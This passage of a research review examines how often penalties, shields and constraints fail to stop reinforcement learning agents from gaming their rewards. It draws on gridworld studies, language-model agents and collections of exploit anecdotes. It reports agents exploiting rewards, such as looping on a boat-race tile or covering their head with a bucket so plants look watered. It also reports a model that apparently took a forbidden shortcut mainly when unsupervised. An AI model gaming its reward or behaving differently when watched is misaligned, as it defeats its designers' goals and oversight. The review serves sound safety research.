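| Cheating penalty | Wu and Tang | Yes | Kept violating |
| Cheating penalty | Khalifa and colleagues | Yes | Kept violating |
| Cheating penalty | Baldo and colleagues | Yes | Kept violating, new exploit |
| Cheating penalty or limit | Beigi and colleagues | Yes | Kept violating |

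Agents kept committing violations in 17 of the 23 studies, and at least one version of the repair worked in 15. Agents gave up the task in eight studies and found a new exploit in five. These counts are not failure rates, because a study that tried more versions had more chances to produce each outcome.

All five studies that found new exploits were among the 13 that measured the true objective separately. The other ten had no such measure and may have missed exploits. But in most of those ten, the agent had little to gain from causing the hazards being tested, so there may also have been fewer exploits to find.

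### What constraint benchmarks leave out

A constraint benchmark such as Safety Gym records the return and the stated cost. If an agent switches to an exploit that the cost function doesn't cover, its return is high and its cost is low, as they would be after a successful repair. With a limit of 6 collisions, the ranking that Ray and colleagues use would even put the slow loop above finishing the race, because both meet the limit and the loop earns more.

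A high return and few violations can also make a repair seem effective when agents would have done as well without it. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) compared agents with and without a shield in several small grid worlds with pits. In one group of these worlds, the shield made hardly any difference to the return or the number of violations, possibly because the pits were further from the best paths. The researchers could tell that agents found safe routes by themselves only because they had also trained some without a shield.

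*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists both Safety Gym and *AI Safety Gridworlds*, but only the gridworlds have a hidden score for the true objective. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses five of the gridworlds, including one in which a box can get stuck in a corner. It reports that pushing the box into the corner earns 45 points of visible reward but only 35 on the hidden score, while pushing it sideways earns 43 on both. If only return and cost were recorded, pushing the box into the corner would look better unless the designer had listed trapped boxes as a cost.

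Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on their gridworlds. In four of the problems, including the box problem and the boat race, both algorithms earned high visible reward but low hidden scores. In another of the four, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but earns reward for each plant that looks watered. Both algorithms learned to put a bucket over the agent's head, which made every plant look watered.

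A hidden score is useful only if it is kept out of training. Leike and colleagues write that using it to train an agent would not be progress, because each score fits one small environment. Krakovna and colleagues came close to doing this when they used the true score to choose their penalty weights. Leike and colleagues also didn't test any penalties or constraints, so they measured how often the two algorithms gamed the reward but not how often a repair would have failed.

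### The gridworlds as text

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* turned the gridworlds into text for language models. At each step, the model received the grid as a pattern of characters, along with its last few moves, and chose a direction. The prompt contained nothing about goals, rewards or safety. Four models from 2025 first played without training, for at most 50 steps per episode.

In the problem with the supervisor, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 points of visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. The scores differ only when the agent takes the shortcut unsupervised, which lowers the hidden score by 30 points. The gap of 14.7 therefore means that it did so in about 49 percent of episodes, or nearly every time the supervisor was absent. But like the other three models, it also preferred the shortcut when the supervisor was present. Nobody had told it about the penalty, so the gap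 doesn't show that it was taking advantage of the supervisor's absence.

Other scores from untrained models are equally hard to interpret. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping between two tiles, which resembled the familiar exploit but earned only 9.43 points of visible reward, compared with 24.07 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which drove laps. In a problem that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, the same Qwen model got a high hidden score by accident, because it misidentified the tile that could shut it down as an item to collect and walked onto it.

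Training produced clearer evidence of gaming. The researchers trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. In the boat race, all of them learned to step on and off one arrow tile. An agent can enter the tile 25 times in 50 steps, earning 3 points each time and losing 1 point per step, for a maximum reward of 25. The two largest models reached about 22. Their hidden score ended near zero, compared with about 50 for driving laps.

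With the supervisor, the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 points of visible reward and 10 of hidden reward in two of three runs. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 visible and 25 hidden. The paper describes the gap between visible and hidden reward as narrower for the larger model, but in these rounded figures it is 15 points for both. The larger model scored 15 more visible points than the smaller one, which is what an agent would gain by avoiding a 30-point penalty in half of its episodes. It had probably learned to avoid the shortcut when the supervisor was watching and take it otherwise. If so, it was gaming the penalty more precisely than the smaller model, even though its hidden score was also higher.

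The researchers tried to fix this by crediting individual moves, encouraging exploration, lengthening the model's memory of its moves and adding randomness, but none of these changes solved the problem. They didn't try a constraint or a penalty for the exploit. Training did include a small KL penalty, but they didn't test other weights for it.

### Why case collections can't supply the rate

Collections of anecdotes contain many exploits but were not meant to be representative. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, maintains a public spreadsheet of specification gaming that draws on several earlier lists and on examples people submit through a form. Krakovna also helped compile *AI Finds A Way* (August 2026), for which Dharna and colleagues posted a call on social media and contacted researchers they thought might have a suitable story. Of its 26 cases, 16 are newly documented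 and 10 come from public sources.

The call asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and included a sample anecdote to show how surprising a case should be. People had nothing to send if their agent behaved as expected or if they found an exploit too ordinary to mention. In a reply to a post by Alex on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reinforcement learning researcher described an agent that killed itself to avoid further negative rewards. The researcher had programmed the reward incorrectly and didn't consider the result very notable.

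Successful repairs can also go unreported. The 2022 paper on controlling a fusion device mentions neither reward gaming nor a repair, but Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's lead researchers, described an exploit on a podcast in 2023. As Dharna and colleagues recount, an agent kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils that had another purpose, which put a lot of strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team removed the coils from the agent's available actions and retrained it. The new agent controlled the plasma without the strain. This was an objective-side repair to a system whose physics nobody could change.

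At least eight of the 26 accounts mention a repair, and in all eight the researchers describe it as effective against the exploit it targeted. The collection probably understates how often repairs fail, because people telling a story about an exploit tend to finish with the fix that worked and leave out the penalties they tried before it. It probably also overstates how often agents exploit their rewards.

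### A count before and after repair

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, came closest to counting exploits before and after repairs in many environments. They analysed 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. A panel of five experts agreed on a true objective for each environment. Three experts then labelled 2,156 of the episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3 percent of them. Automatic detectors labelled the rest.

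| Repair | Reduction in hacking | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural constraints | 28.1% | 5.7% |
| Reward rebalancing | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| Several objectives in the reward | 41.3% | 6.8% |
| Adversarial training | 47.8% | 8.4% |
| Combined approach | 54.6% | 9.1% |

If hacking started at 21.3 percent, constraints would reduce it to about 15 percent and the combined approach to about 10 percent. However, Shihab and colleagues don't explain what the constraints forbade, how many agents they retrained, or whether experts or detectors counted the remaining exploits.

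That last omission matters because the detectors make mistakes. On the episodes that experts had labelled, they caught 81.7 percent of the hacking, and 78.4 percent of their alarms were correct. At those rates, they would flag about 6 percent of honest episodes, so even a perfect repair would seem to reduce hacking by only about 73 percent. A new exploit that the detectors missed would instead make a repair look better than it was.

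Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The study used ten runs for each combination of environment and algorithm, or 750 runs in all, an average of about 20 episodes per run. Yet Shihab and colleagues report that hacking typically emerged between episodes 200 and 800. They may have kept only a sample of the episodes, but they don't say so. In three simulated applications, hacking fell from 11.6–18.7 percent of episodes to 2.9–4.2 percent. That is a reduction of at least 64 percent in each, well above the 54.6 percent they report for the combined approach, and they don't explain the difference.

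The study also ended after one round of repair. It doesn't report whether agents found new exploits when training continued, so its results don't show which repairs lasted.

### What a usable rate would need

To calculate a usable failure rate, researchers would need a fixed set of environments, chosen before anyone knew which repairs would work in them. Each environment would need at least one known exploit and a legitimate way to do the task. Without a legitimate way, researchers could not tell whether an agent had given up or had no good option.

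Each environment would also need a hidden true score. The people designing the repairs should see only what a designer would normally see, such as the visible reward, the recorded costs and some examples of behaviour. Other people would use the hidden score to classify the outcomes afterwards.

One round of repair would not be enough, because the agent would have to train again after each repair and the designers would have to respond to whatever exploit it found next. Baldo and colleagues did this with language models that wrote counselling replies, and their system added penalties almost as quickly in the second half of training as in the first. A test that stopped after the first few penalties would have missed most of the habits the system went on to penalize.

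The tests would also have to increase optimization strength, through longer training or more capable agents. The Road Runner agent got past its blocker only after 16 million frames, so a shorter experiment would have made the blocker look successful. Researchers would then report a failure rate for each level of optimization.

Measuring how often a repair fails would take many more training runs than is usual. If a repair works in all three of its runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63 percent, because a repair that fails that often has a 5 percent chance of working three times in a row. With five successes and no failures, the upper limit is 45 percent. It takes 59 successes without a failure to bring the limit below 5 percent.
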